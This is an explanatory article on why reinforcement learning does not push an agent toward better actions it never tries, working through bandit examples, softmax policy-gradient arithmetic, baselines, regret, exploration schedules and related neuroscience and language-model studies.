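# Why reinforcement learning gives no push toward better actions an agent never tries

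## How a reinforcement learner updates on what it does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a language model, learns from numerical scores for its own actions rather than from being shown the right ones. After the agent acts and receives a score, a learning rule adjusts it so that actions with good scores become more likely. The rule receives scores only for actions the agent took.

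Suppose an agent can press button A for a reward of 1 or button B for a reward of 10, but it always presses A. Each press gives the reward of 1 that the agent has learned to predict, and it keeps pressing A. The learning rule never uses the reward of 10 in its calculations, because the agent has never pressed B.

Pressing A is an *inferior habit*, a learned rule of behaviour that earns less than another action open to the agent. A *counterfactual reward argument* is the inference from "this behaviour would earn more reward" to "training will produce this behaviour". This inference fails for the two-button agent because it never presses B, so training doesn't teach it to do so, even though an onlooker who can see both payouts knows that B would earn more. Most practical agents do sometimes try other actions, and how much that helps depends on the details of the learning rule.

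### Policy, reward and value

In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) build an agent from a few parts. The *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each situation, usually a set of probabilities. In the two-button task, one policy is to press A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, and another is to press A every time. The *reward* is a single number the agent receives after an action.

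A *value estimate* is a number that represents the agent's current prediction of the reward that will follow a situation or an action. It is stored in a table or produced by a neural network, and it can be badly wrong. If the agent estimates an action's value by averaging the rewards that followed it, an action it has never taken has no average, so its estimate is the default the programmer chose, often zero. In tasks with many steps, the value covers all the reward still to come, so a situation that gives no reward itself can have a high value if it regularly leads to situations that give high rewards.

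The two-button task is a *bandit*, a task with one situation and several actions, where the agent sees only the reward of the action it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Sutton and Barto also give the example of a doctor who chooses between experimental treatments for a series of seriously ill patients. The doctor learns how each patient fared on the treatment given, but not how that patient would have fared on another.

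*Exploration* means taking actions other than the one the agent currently judges best. It usually lowers reward in the short run, since the other actions are often worse, but it is how a simple trial-and-error learner finds out that one of them is better. The most basic method is to act at random a small fraction of the time.

### The reward-prediction error

Many of the learning rules in Sutton and Barto's book share one shape. The agent holds an old estimate, observes something that serves as a target, and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

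$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \alpha \,(\text{target} - \text{old estimate})$$

The number $\alpha$ is the step size, usually a small fraction. The bracket is the error in the estimate. In a bandit the target is just the reward $r$, and the bracket becomes the *reward-prediction error* in its one-step form:

$$\delta = r - V$$

where $V$ is the value estimate for the action taken. Suppose the two-button agent starts with an estimate of 0 for button A and a step size of 0.1. It presses A and receives 1. The error is $1 - 0 = 1$, and the estimate rises to 0.1. On the next press the error is 0.9 and the estimate rises to 0.19. After fifty presses the estimate stands at about 0.995 and the error has almost vanished. From then on A pays what the agent expects and there is next to nothing left to learn from it. The estimate for B is still at its default.

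Tasks with several steps need a richer version, because much of what makes an action good may come later. An agent could wait until the end of the task, add up the rewards and compare the total with its original estimate. *Temporal-difference learning* does not wait. It uses the value estimate of the next situation as a stand-in for everything still to come:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

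Here $s$ is the situation the agent was in, $s'$ is the one it reached, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error is the reward received plus the change in expected future reward, or $r + [V(s') - V(s)]$ when $\gamma = 1$.

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a drive home from work. The "rewards" in their example are minutes of travel, so a bigger number is bad news for the driver, but the arithmetic of prediction is the same. Leaving the office, the driver predicts a journey of 30 minutes. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the prediction for the rest of the trip is 35 minutes. With no discounting, the error for "leaving the office" is

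$$\delta = 5 + 35 - 30 = 10$$

and with a step size of one half, that estimate moves from 30 to 35 before the car has left the car park. The highway turns out to be quick (an error of −5), then a slow truck blocks a side road (+5), the last stretch behind it takes a little longer than predicted (+3), and the final street takes exactly as long as the driver thought (0). The trip takes 43 minutes in all. The five errors add up to 13, which is the gap between the first prediction and the outcome, so the temporal-difference method delivers in instalments what a learner who waited until arrival would get in one piece.

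All five errors concern the road the driver took. They would be the same even if another route would have taken 25 minutes.

### Changing the policy directly

Some agents choose actions by comparing value estimates. Others have a policy with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and the learning rule changes those parameters directly. The *policy gradient* is the direction in parameter space that raises the policy's expected reward fastest. The two-button problem is easiest to write down for methods that follow this gradient.

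Write $\pi_\theta(a)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$. The agent draws an action, receives reward $r$, and updates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

The last factor is the direction the parameters must move to make the action just taken more likely. The bracketed term sets the size and sign of the move. It subtracts a *baseline* $b$, often the value estimate, from the reward. The action becomes more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

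With the value estimate as baseline, the bracketed term estimates the action's *advantage*, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average in that situation. The update is this estimate times the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. The gradient of $\log \pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, and the division compensates for common actions getting more updates than rare ones. Without it, as Sutton and Barto point out, the policy could end up favoring an action just because it was chosen often.

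A common way to build such a policy is to give each action a numerical preference and turn the preferences into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e$ raised to the preference. When the agent takes action $a$, its preference changes by $\alpha(r-b)(1-\pi(a))$, and the preference of every other action $c$ changes by $-\alpha(r-b)\,\pi(c)$. The other preferences move in the opposite direction because the probabilities must sum to one.

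Put the two buttons into this rule. Say the policy presses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and by luck has drawn only A so far, so that its average reward, which serves as the baseline, is 1. With a step size of 0.1:

- If the agent draws A again, it receives 1, the bracket is $1 - 1 = 0$, and nothing changes.
- If it draws B, it receives 10 and the bracket is 9. B's preference rises by 0.72 and A's falls by 0.72, which takes the probability of B from 0.2 to about 0.51.

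A single press of B is enough to undo most of the habit. Until that press, the rule leaves the policy where it is.

The update uses only the action the agent drew, which makes it a *sampled estimate* of the gradient. The *exact gradient* averages over all the actions the policy could take:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,(\mu_a - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

with $J$ the expected reward and $\mu_a$ the average reward of action $a$. To compute it, one would need to know $\mu_a$ for every action, including the untried ones, and an agent that knew that would have no bandit problem to solve. Over many draws from the same policy the sampled estimates average out to the exact gradient. Over a few draws they can be far from it.

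The baseline drops out of that average. Its total contribution is $b \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The baseline does change how noisy the updates are. Sutton and Barto ran this algorithm on random ten-armed bandits whose average rewards lay around 4, and it did much worse without the baseline. This is because, when nearly every reward is positive and nothing is subtracted, the update raises the probability of nearly every action the agent draws, good or bad.

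A baseline may affect more than the noise in the updates, though. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of baselines that give equally noisy updates and found that the lower one made policies settle early on whatever they had sampled, while the higher one kept them trying alternatives. One test used a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, so even the worthless arm scored $0 - (-1) = 1$ and became more likely each time the agent pulled it. Depending on the step size, 5, 14 or 22 per cent of the runs ended up on the worthless arm. The test used natural policy gradient, which in this task takes larger steps when the agent draws an unlikely arm, and the paper proves a more favourable result for the plain update. The percentages should therefore not be applied to the rule above, but they show that two baselines with the same average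 update can lead an agent to different behaviour.

For longer tasks, the bracketed term in the update must change. One option is to let the agent finish a *rollout*, a complete attempt at the task sampled from the policy, and replace $r$ with the total reward that followed each action. Another is to use the temporal-difference error $\delta$ as the bracketed term. Sutton and Barto call this an actor–critic method. One set of parameters (the critic) holds the value estimates, another (the actor) holds the policy, and the same $\delta$ corrects both.

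The updates in this section are *on-policy*, meaning that the agent learns only from actions drawn from its current policy. Q-learning, the best-known off-policy method, can estimate the values of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. But the policy the agent follows still determines which estimates get updated, and the convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep updating its estimate for every action in every situation.

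When a learner stores its estimates in a table, each has its own cell, and changing one doesn't affect the rest. A neural network represents a policy or a value with parameters shared across many situations and actions, an approach called *function approximation*, so an update on one action also changes the probabilities or estimated values of others.

### Scores and labels

In supervised learning, the training data pair each situation with a label that gives the correct answer. Sutton and Barto call this kind of feedback instruction and call the feedback in reinforcement learning evaluation. The label is the same whatever the learner answers, whereas a reward indicates how good the learner's answer was, but not whether it was the best or worst one available.

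Supervised and reinforcement learners with the same kind of policy have similar update rules. The supervised learner moves its parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, where $y$ is the label. The reinforcement learner moves along $(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$, where $a$ is the action it chose. If a trainer labelled the two-button task, the label would always be "B", and the first update would make B more likely even if the agent had pressed A. With softmax preferences, the push toward B would be $\alpha(1 - \pi(B))$, which is largest when B is rare. The reward for pressing A, by contrast, is 1 whether the reward for B is 10 or 0, so it gives the agent no information about B. Pure supervised learning has no exploration problem because the trainer has already found the right action.

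### The same error term in the brain

Temporal-difference learning began as both an algorithm and a model of animal learning, based partly on an effect called blocking. If a light always comes before food, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows, the rat learns nothing about the sound because it already expected the food. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, connected learning from surprise to recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. Before training, most of the neurons fired a burst when the monkey received a drop of juice. After several days in which a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due. Schultz and colleagues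 showed that $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ reproduces this pattern, since it is positive when a reward is a surprise, zero when the reward is expected, and negative when an expected reward is missing.

Neuroscientists now disagree about how well the formula describes dopamine, as The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* recounts. The algorithms above do not depend on the answer, because their error term is programmed in. In mice steering through a virtual maze, some dopamine neurons responded to visual cues and others to movement, which the simple model could not explain. Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, proposes that dopamine prompts an animal to look back for the cause of a meaningful event. When his group gave mice repeated unexpected sugar rewards, dopamine release rose, whereas the classic model predicts a fall. Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington,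 at the Janelia Research Campus, argue that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns. Defenders of the prediction-error model mostly want to amend it. Nathaniel Daw and Ilana Witten at Princeton suggest that each neuron computes a prediction error from its own small subset of the inputs. Joe Paton of the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme says his group repeated Namboodiri's tests and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models, though that work was unpublished when The Transmitter reported it. Namboodiri calls this a fair point but objects that no single version of the model fits all the results.

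## Why an action never taken gets no update toward it

An agent can fail to press button B for several reasons. Its policy might give B a probability of exactly zero. The probability might be above zero but so small that even a learner given the reward for every action would move toward B very slowly. Or B might have had a reasonable probability, and the agent happened to draw A every time. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because drawing more actions from a fixed policy will eventually sample B only if its probability is above zero.

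### The exact gradient toward an unlikely action

In symbols, the softmax policy is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_c e^{\theta_c}}$$

Most papers call the preference $\theta_a$ the action's *logit*. If $\theta_a$ rises a little, $\pi(a)$ grows at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$. Each other probability $\pi(c)$ shrinks at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(c)$, because the total has to stay at one. With $\mu_a$ as the average reward of action $a$, the effect on the expected reward $J$ is

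$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)(1-\pi(a))\,\mu_a - \sum_{c \neq a}\pi(a)\pi(c)\,\mu_c = \pi(a)\,(\mu_a - J)$$

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this formula. The exact gradient on an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage, $\mu_a - J$.

If an action's probability is zero, so is its gradient, whether its reward would be 10 or 10 million. A softmax policy never assigns a probability of exactly zero, since $e$ raised to a finite number is always positive. Exact zeros can arise when a programmer removes an action from the available options, a program discards the least likely actions before sampling, or a computer rounds a tiny probability to zero. An agent that always picks the action with the highest value estimate also gives every other action a probability of zero.

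The zero gradient depends on the softmax. Suppose instead that the two-button agent's only adjustable parameter is $p$, the probability of pressing B. The expected reward is then $(1-p) \times 1 + p \times 10 = 1 + 9p$, which has a slope of 9 even at $p = 0$. A learner that followed the exact gradient would start pressing B straight away. But computing that slope requires B's reward of 10, which an agent that has only ever pressed A has never observed, however its policy is parameterized.

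### A habit, a poor action and a best action

In a bandit with three actions, a habitual action gives a reward of 1, a poor action gives 0 and the best action gives 10. The policy chooses them with probabilities 0.989999, 0.01 and 0.000001, so its expected reward is 0.990009. The last column below shows the relative change in each probability after one exact step with a step size of 0.1.

| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Gradient on logit | Change in probability |
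|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 1 | 0.989999 | 0.009991 | 0.009891 | +0.002% |
| Poor | 0 | 0.01 | −0.990009 | −0.009900 | −0.196% |
| Best | 10 | 0.000001 | 9.009991 | 0.000009 | −0.097% |

The best action's advantage is about 900 times the habit's, but its probability is almost a million times smaller, so the gradient on the habit's logit is about 1,100 times the gradient on the best action's.

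The best action's logit does rise, and yet the action becomes less likely. This is because a softmax probability depends on how a logit compares with the others. For a small step, the change in probability is

$$\Delta\pi(a) \approx \pi(a)\Big(\Delta\theta_a - \sum_c \pi(c)\,\Delta\theta_c\Big)$$

so an action gains only if its logit rises by more than the policy's average logit does. That average is almost entirely the habit's logit. The step still raises expected reward, because it moves probability from the poor action to the habit.

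The best action's probability keeps falling for a long time. Write $p$ for the poor action's probability and $q$ for the best action's. While the habit has nearly all the probability, the best action's logit rises at a rate of about $9q$ and the average logit at about $p - 9q$. The best action therefore loses probability until $18q$ exceeds $p$, which happens once the poor action is less than about 18 times as likely as the best one. If the learner takes small exact steps from the starting point in the table, the best action's probability falls from one in a million to about six in a billion before it starts to rise. The best action does eventually become the most likely, but this can take a very long time.

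Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, saw a similar decline in small language models. The models played text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failed tries with the key, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers wrote all the games that the models first learned from, so they could set how often those games showed the switch to the hammer. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. Training also cut the small initial probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

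More training still helped at the level of 1 in 232, where 15 of 20 runs learned to switch when the researchers gave them four or eight times as much. If the probability had been exactly zero and there had been no other route to the hammer, extra training would have changed nothing. The experiment doesn't directly test the formula above, because it used sampled updates and a neural network, whose shared parameters mean that learning about one action can affect another.

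### An action the agent did not draw

An agent that works from samples can also miss an action by chance. If the three-action policy stays as it is, the probability that 10,000 draws all miss the best action is

$$(1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99$$

and the agent needs about 693,000 draws for an even chance of seeing it once. Samples can miss likelier actions too. A policy that presses B with probability 0.2 will still press A ten times in a row in about 11 per cent of cases.

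Until the agent draws the best action, that action's reward does not affect what the agent learns. If the reward were −10 or 10,000 instead of 10, the same draws would produce the same updates, although the exact gradient would be different.

After each draw, Mei and colleagues estimate the drawn action's reward as its actual reward divided by its probability, and they set the estimate for every other action to zero. The best action has a reward of 10 and a probability of one in a million, so its estimate is 10 million when it is drawn and zero otherwise. The average of these estimates is 10, which is correct, but no single estimate is close to it.

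The updates to the best action's logit are just as lopsided. With a step size of $\alpha$ and no baseline, the logit rises by about $10\alpha$ when the agent draws the best action and falls by $0.000001\alpha$ each time it draws the habit. Averaged over all possible draws, this gives the small positive gradient in the table, but in about 99 of every 100 runs of 10,000 draws, the logit never rises.

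### What a draw of the habit does to the other actions

The sampled update does move the logits of undrawn actions. The change, $-\alpha(r-b)\,\pi(c)$ for an undrawn action $c$, depends on that action's present probability but not on its reward. Here is what one draw of the habit does, with a step size of 0.1 and three different baselines:

| Baseline | Error $r-b$ | Habit's logit | Poor action's logit | Best action's logit |
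|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | +1 | +0.0010 | −0.0010 | −0.0000001 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.0010 | +0.0010 | +0.0000001 |

Once the agent has learned that its habitual action gives a reward of 1, its baseline is 1, so the error is zero and no logit changes. The same thing can happen with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem and uses their mean reward as the baseline. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every error is zero, even when none of them included a better action that was available.

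A baseline of 0 is typical of the start of training, when the value estimate is still at its default. The habit yields more reward than predicted, so the update raises its probability and lowers that of both other actions. The best action loses about 0.1 per cent of its probability, although the agent has no evidence against it.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect in language models, where the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments from which a model builds its text. It splits the change in the total probability of all correct tokens after one update into two parts, one from the tokens the model sampled and one from the tokens it did not. The sampled part never lowers this probability, but the unsampled part can, because when the sampled rewards are positive on balance, the update lowers the logits of all unsampled tokens, including the correct ones.

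A token with probability $p$ is missing from a batch of $N$ draws with probability $(1-p)^N$, so larger batches reduce the problem. Liu and colleagues simulated a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. Some correct tokens became less likely when batches were small, but every correct token became more likely when batches were very large (up to 51,200 draws). The batch size needed depends on the token's probability. A batch of 512, the size they used to train a real language model, would include a one-in-a-million token about once in 2,000 batches.

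The baseline could be 2 if the habit's reward used to be 2 and is now 1. The reward is then lower than predicted, so the habit's logit falls. The other logits rise in proportion to their actions' current probabilities, so the poor action's logit rises 10,000 times as much as the best action's. The poor action's probability rises by about 0.00002 and the best action's by about 0.000000001, a difference of roughly 20,000 times. The update would be the same if the poor action and the best action swapped rewards.

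Several papers derive the same pattern for language models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that penalising a token from a wrong answer raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) points out that, therefore, if the penalised token is not the model's top choice, the top choice gets the largest rise. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that divides nearly all its probability among a few tokens and leaves very little for the thousands of others. When one of the favoured tokens is penalised, almost all the probability it loses goes to the other favoured tokens.

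These derivations cover a single small update. Over many updates, a high baseline can still help by keeping the agent trying alternatives, which Chung and colleagues call *non-committal* behaviour. They ran natural policy gradient on a bandit whose three arms had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy chose the arm with reward 0 about 88 per cent of the time and the best arm about 0.6 per cent of the time. With a low baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the arm with reward 0.7. With a higher baseline that gave equally noisy updates, all 15 reached the best arm. But 0.6 per cent is 6,000 times larger than one in a million, so these agents had a realistic chance of trying the best arm early on.

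The best action loses more probability when the agent draws the poor action than when it draws the habit. Suppose the baseline is 1 and the agent draws the poor action, which has a reward of 0. The error is −1, and because the poor action was unlikely, its logit falls by 0.099, about a hundred times as far as any logit moved in the table above. The habit's logit rises by almost the same amount, so the best action loses about 9 per cent of its probability in this one update. When the agent tries something other than the habit and gets a poor result, the update pushes it back to the habit, and this accounts for nearly all of the best action's decline under the exact gradient.

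### The same gap in a table of action values

The arithmetic is simpler for an agent that keeps a table of value estimates, because each draw changes only one entry. Suppose the entries are 1 for the habit, 0 for the poor action and 0 for the best action, which still has its default value because the agent has never tried it.

Repeating the habit keeps its entry at 1. If the habit's payoff dropped to 0.5, its entry would sink toward 0.5 while the best action's entry stayed at 0, so an agent that picks the highest entry would keep choosing the habit. If the programmer had set the default to 20, the agent would have tried the best action early on, because the entry for each action it tried would soon have fallen below the entries of untried actions.

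The entries in a table of estimates don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the estimate for an untried action doesn't change, whereas its softmax logit can drift up or down. If the agent turns its estimates into probabilities, the probability of choosing the untried action can still change. When the estimate for the habitual action rises, less probability is left for the other actions, even though their estimates are the same.

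People don't seem to learn quite this way. *Computational mechanisms underlying latent value updating of unchosen actions* describes an experiment in which participants chose among several options and saw only the result of the one they picked. A reward made them less likely to choose an option they had previously passed over, and a loss made them more likely to. They behaved as if they had revised the unchosen option's value in the opposite direction to the result they saw. This didn't help them, because the options' payoffs were unrelated. Their behaviour resembles the softmax update after a draw of the habit, since in both cases the appeal of an unchosen option changes without any information about what it pays.

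### Prediction error and regret

An observer who knows all three payoffs can see that the agent loses 9 each time it takes its habitual action. Bandit researchers call this loss *regret*, defined as the reward of the best available action minus the reward of the action taken. Regret is easy to confuse with the reward-prediction error.

$$\text{prediction error} = r - V \qquad\qquad \text{regret} = \mu_{\text{best}} - r$$

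Suppose the agent has learned to expect a reward of 1. When it takes its habitual action, the prediction error is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the regret is $10 - 1 = 9$. If it then takes the best action for the first time, the prediction error is $10 - 1 = 9$ and the regret is zero. So a prediction error of zero means only that the agent predicted its reward accurately, and it may still be earning far less than it could.

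The formula that Schultz and colleagues matched to the firing of dopamine neurons has the same limit. It compares the juice the monkey received with what the monkey expected, and has no term for a larger drink the monkey could have had by doing something else.

The exact gradient on the best action's logit is the policy's expected regret times the best action's probability. The policy earns 0.990009 on average, so its expected regret is about 9.01, but the gradient on that logit is only about 0.000009. Mei and colleagues prove more generally that the length of the whole gradient is at least the best action's probability times the expected regret. This lower bound is strong when the best action is common, but when the action is very rare, the gradient can be close to zero even if the regret is large.

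An agent in a bandit can't compute its regret, because it would need to know the reward of the best action. Researchers know that reward because they wrote the task, so they can compute regret and use it to compare algorithms. A theorem that an algorithm has low regret describes its performance and doesn't imply that the algorithm receives regret as a signal.

### Learners who see the payoffs they missed

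Some learners can see what reward the other actions would have brought. An investor who buys one share can look up the price of another the next day. Economists and psychologists call these missed rewards *forgone payoffs*. Seeing them removes the obstacle in all the examples so far, where the learner saw only the reward for the action it took.

Suppose the three-action agent sees all three rewards after every draw. If it keeps a table, it can update every entry each time. With a step size of 0.1, the best action's entry rises from 0 to 1 after the first draw and to 1.9 after the second, which puts it above the habitual action's entry. The agent then takes the best action for the first time on its third draw.

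A softmax agent benefits less if it uses these rewards to compute the ordinary exact gradient. Although it knows every reward, the formula still multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, so the best action falls further behind the habit at first, as before. The natural policy gradient leaves out that multiplication. Mei and colleagues show that when all the rewards are known, this method adds the step size times each action's reward to that action's logit. With a step size of 0.1, the habit's logit rises by 0.1 per step and the best action's by 1. If the best action starts with a probability of one in a million, it overtakes the habit after 16 steps.

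That speed depends on knowing the payoffs of the actions the agent didn't take. If the same rule has to use sampled rewards, with zero in place of every reward the agent did not see, then each time the agent takes its habitual action, the update raises that action's logit and leaves the best action's logit unchanged.

Lohrenz and colleagues (2007), in *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task*, tested whether people learn from forgone payoffs. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to record the brain activity of 54 people making a series of investment decisions. After each decision, participants saw the outcome and knew how they would have done with a different choice. For instance, if someone invests half of their money and the market rises by 10 per cent, they gain 5 per cent and can work out that investing everything would have gained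 them 10. The researchers call the difference between what a person got and what they could have got a *fictive error*, which is close to regret but is a quantity the learner can compute.

Fictive errors strongly predicted how people changed their investments, with larger errors leading to larger changes, according to *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression*, a review of this research. The errors also tracked activity in the ventral caudate, a region that responds to reward and receives input from dopamine neurons. This correlation can't show that the region computes the fictive error or causes the change in behaviour. The behavioural result is more direct evidence that people use forgone payoffs, but it applies only when they can see those payoffs. The participants always knew what the alternative would have paid, information that an agent in a bandit never gets.

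Later studies with the same kind of task suggest that people handle fictive errors and reward-prediction errors separately. In *Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals*, Gu, Kirk and colleagues (2013) asked participants to use reappraisal, which means deliberately thinking about an event differently to change how it feels. Reappraisal weakened the influence of fictive errors on people's investments but not that of reward-prediction errors. If both effects came from a single signal, reappraisal should have weakened both.

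People who see a forgone payoff don't always act on it either. Chiu, Lohrenz and Montague (2008) gave the investment game to smokers and found a fictive error signal in their brains that did not guide their choices (*Smokers’ brains compute, but ignore, a fictive error signal*).

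## When an inferior habit survives training

An agent that learns only from its own rewards loses an inferior habit if it tries a better action and the result is good enough to change its later choices. The habit can survive if the agent never tries the better action, tries it once and has bad luck, or stops experimenting too soon. It can also survive in a long task, where the agent can make many good choices and still earn nothing because of one later mistake.

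### Starting estimates that are too low

A *greedy* learner always takes the action with the highest value estimate, so it never tries new actions if their default estimate is below the reward it gets from its habit.

Whether a default is too low depends on how the programmer writes the rewards. Suppose a driver is learning which route home is fastest, and the reward is minus the number of minutes the trip took. A 30-minute trip has a reward of −30 and an untried route has a default estimate of 0, so a greedy driver tries every route at least once. If the programmer adds 100 to every reward, the best route stays the same, but the first trip now has a reward of 70. That is higher than the default of 0, so the driver never tries another route. The programmer can fix this by setting the default above any reward the usual route could give.

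### An unlucky first trial

Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.8 and is the better choice. A greedy learner tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far.

With probability 0.2, the first try of the risky option gives a reward of 0. Its observed average is then 0, below the safe option's 0.5, so the learner never tries the risky option again. Its estimate for that option stays 0.8 too low, and over 1,000 rounds it collects about 300 less reward than it could.

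A good first result doesn't make the learner safe either. One success followed by two failures gives an average of one third, which is below 0.5. If the learner stays with the risky option when the averages are equal, it leaves as soon as failures outnumber successes. Call the probability that this ever happens $x$. Either the first try fails, or it succeeds and the learner must later fall behind by two:

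$$x = 0.2 + 0.8x^2$$

The relevant solution is $x = 0.25$. Out of 100 such learners, about 20 give up after the first try and another 5 give up later.

More tries at the start make this less likely. If the learner has to try the risky option three times before it compares averages, the chance that its average is below 0.5 is about 10 per cent. With five tries the chance is 6 per cent, and with eleven it is about 1 per cent.

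### When a greedy learner can rule out its habit

Repeating the safe option can't show the learner whether it is the better one, because its rewards would be the same either way.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, turn this observation into an exact condition for when greedy learning works. They assume the learner starts with a list of possible reward functions, each of which gives an average reward for every action. A *decoy* is a reward function on the list that gives an inferior action its true average reward but makes that action the best one. A problem is *self-identifiable* if it has no decoys, which means that once the learner knows the average reward of any inferior action, it can conclude that the action is inferior.

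Their greedy learner starts with some warm-up data, finds the reward function that best fits all its data so far, and takes the action that is best under that function. If the problem is self-identifiable, its expected total regret after $t$ rounds grows only logarithmically, whatever the warm-up data:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(t)] \le T_0 + \left(\frac{K}{\Gamma}\right)^2 O(\log t)$$

Here $T_0$ is the number of warm-up rounds and $K$ is the number of actions. $\Gamma$ is the smallest gap between an action's true average reward and a different average that some function on the list gives it. If there is a decoy and the learner tries each action exactly once during the warm-up, it has a positive probability of taking the decoy's action in every later round, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time.

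The proof of failure relies on two independent events, each with a positive probability. The warm-up rewards of the other actions must be close to what the decoy predicts, and the average reward of the habitual action must stay close to its true value forever. In the example with the safe and risky options, the first event is the risky option failing on its only try, and the second is certain because the safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of both events may be tiny in general, so the theorem proves that greedy learning can fail but doesn't show that it often does.

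Advance knowledge of the rewards can let a learner correct its habit without trying the risky option again. If it knew that the two options' average rewards add up to 1.3, it could infer from the safe option's reward of 0.5 that the risky one averages 0.8. If it knew only that the best option averages at least 0.7, it could still rule out the safe one.

Such helpful knowledge is uncommon in standard bandit problems. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning fails on almost all problems where rewards are a linear function of an action's features, and on almost all where the learner knows only that similar actions have similar rewards. Greedy learning does succeed in *contextual* bandits, where the situation changes from round to round, if rewards are linear and the situations vary enough. Slivkins and colleagues also show that almost any sensible algorithm succeeds on self-identifiable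 problems, so a greedy learner succeeds there because the problem is easy.

### Incomplete learning

A learner that plans ahead may give up on the better option too. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who can choose from a finite set of prices but doesn't know how demand depends on price. He found that, in general, a seller who follows the optimal policy isn't certain to learn this eventually.

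For example, suppose the learner knows that the safe option gives a reward of 0.5, and thinks the risky one is equally likely to succeed 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the time. It updates this belief correctly after each result and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per round. Its best plan is to keep trying the risky option until failures outnumber successes by two, then switch permanently to the safe option. At that point, the probability that the risky option is better has fallen to about 6 per cent. Another try would reduce the expected immediate reward by about 0.26, which is more than the information gained would be worth.

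If the risky option pays off 80 per cent of the time, a learner following this plan abandons it with probability $(0.2/0.8)^2$, or about 6 per cent. A more patient learner, with a discount factor of 0.99, waits until failures lead by three and abandons the better option about 1.6 per cent of the time. Patience makes the error rarer, but any learner that discounts the future will stop at some point. Even a learning rule that makes the best possible use of its evidence can therefore produce an inferior habit.

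### Exploration that ends too early

Many agents explore a lot at first and less later. Liquin and Gopnik give the example of someone who wants to eat the best pizza and starts by trying lots of different toppings. If an agent cuts its exploration too fast, an early mistake can become permanent.

Suppose a learner had an unlucky first trial and now takes the risky option only when it explores. If it does so with probability $1/t^2$ in round $t$, starting from round 2, the probability that it never tries the option again is

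$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{9}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

even if it goes on forever. With a probability of $1/t$ instead, the chance of no further try in the first $T$ rounds is $1/T$, which shrinks to zero. The difference is that the expected number of tries keeps growing under the second schedule and levels off under the first. Even so, the second schedule gives only about 13 tries in a million rounds.

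A softmax policy explores less as training makes the habit more likely, without any separate exploration schedule, and this can happen before the agent has tried the better action. Even with a schedule that was slow enough for the original task, the agent will miss the change if the better action becomes good only after exploration has ended.

### Rewards that need a long run of correct choices

Some tasks give no reward until the agent has made a series of correct choices. For example, a task might require 20 choices between two alternatives and reward only one sequence. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 attempts on average. This is about as rare as the best action in the earlier three-action bandit, so 10,000 attempts would very likely all fail. Until the first success, every attempt receives zero reward, as expected, so the agent learns nothing, even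 from an attempt with 19 correct choices.

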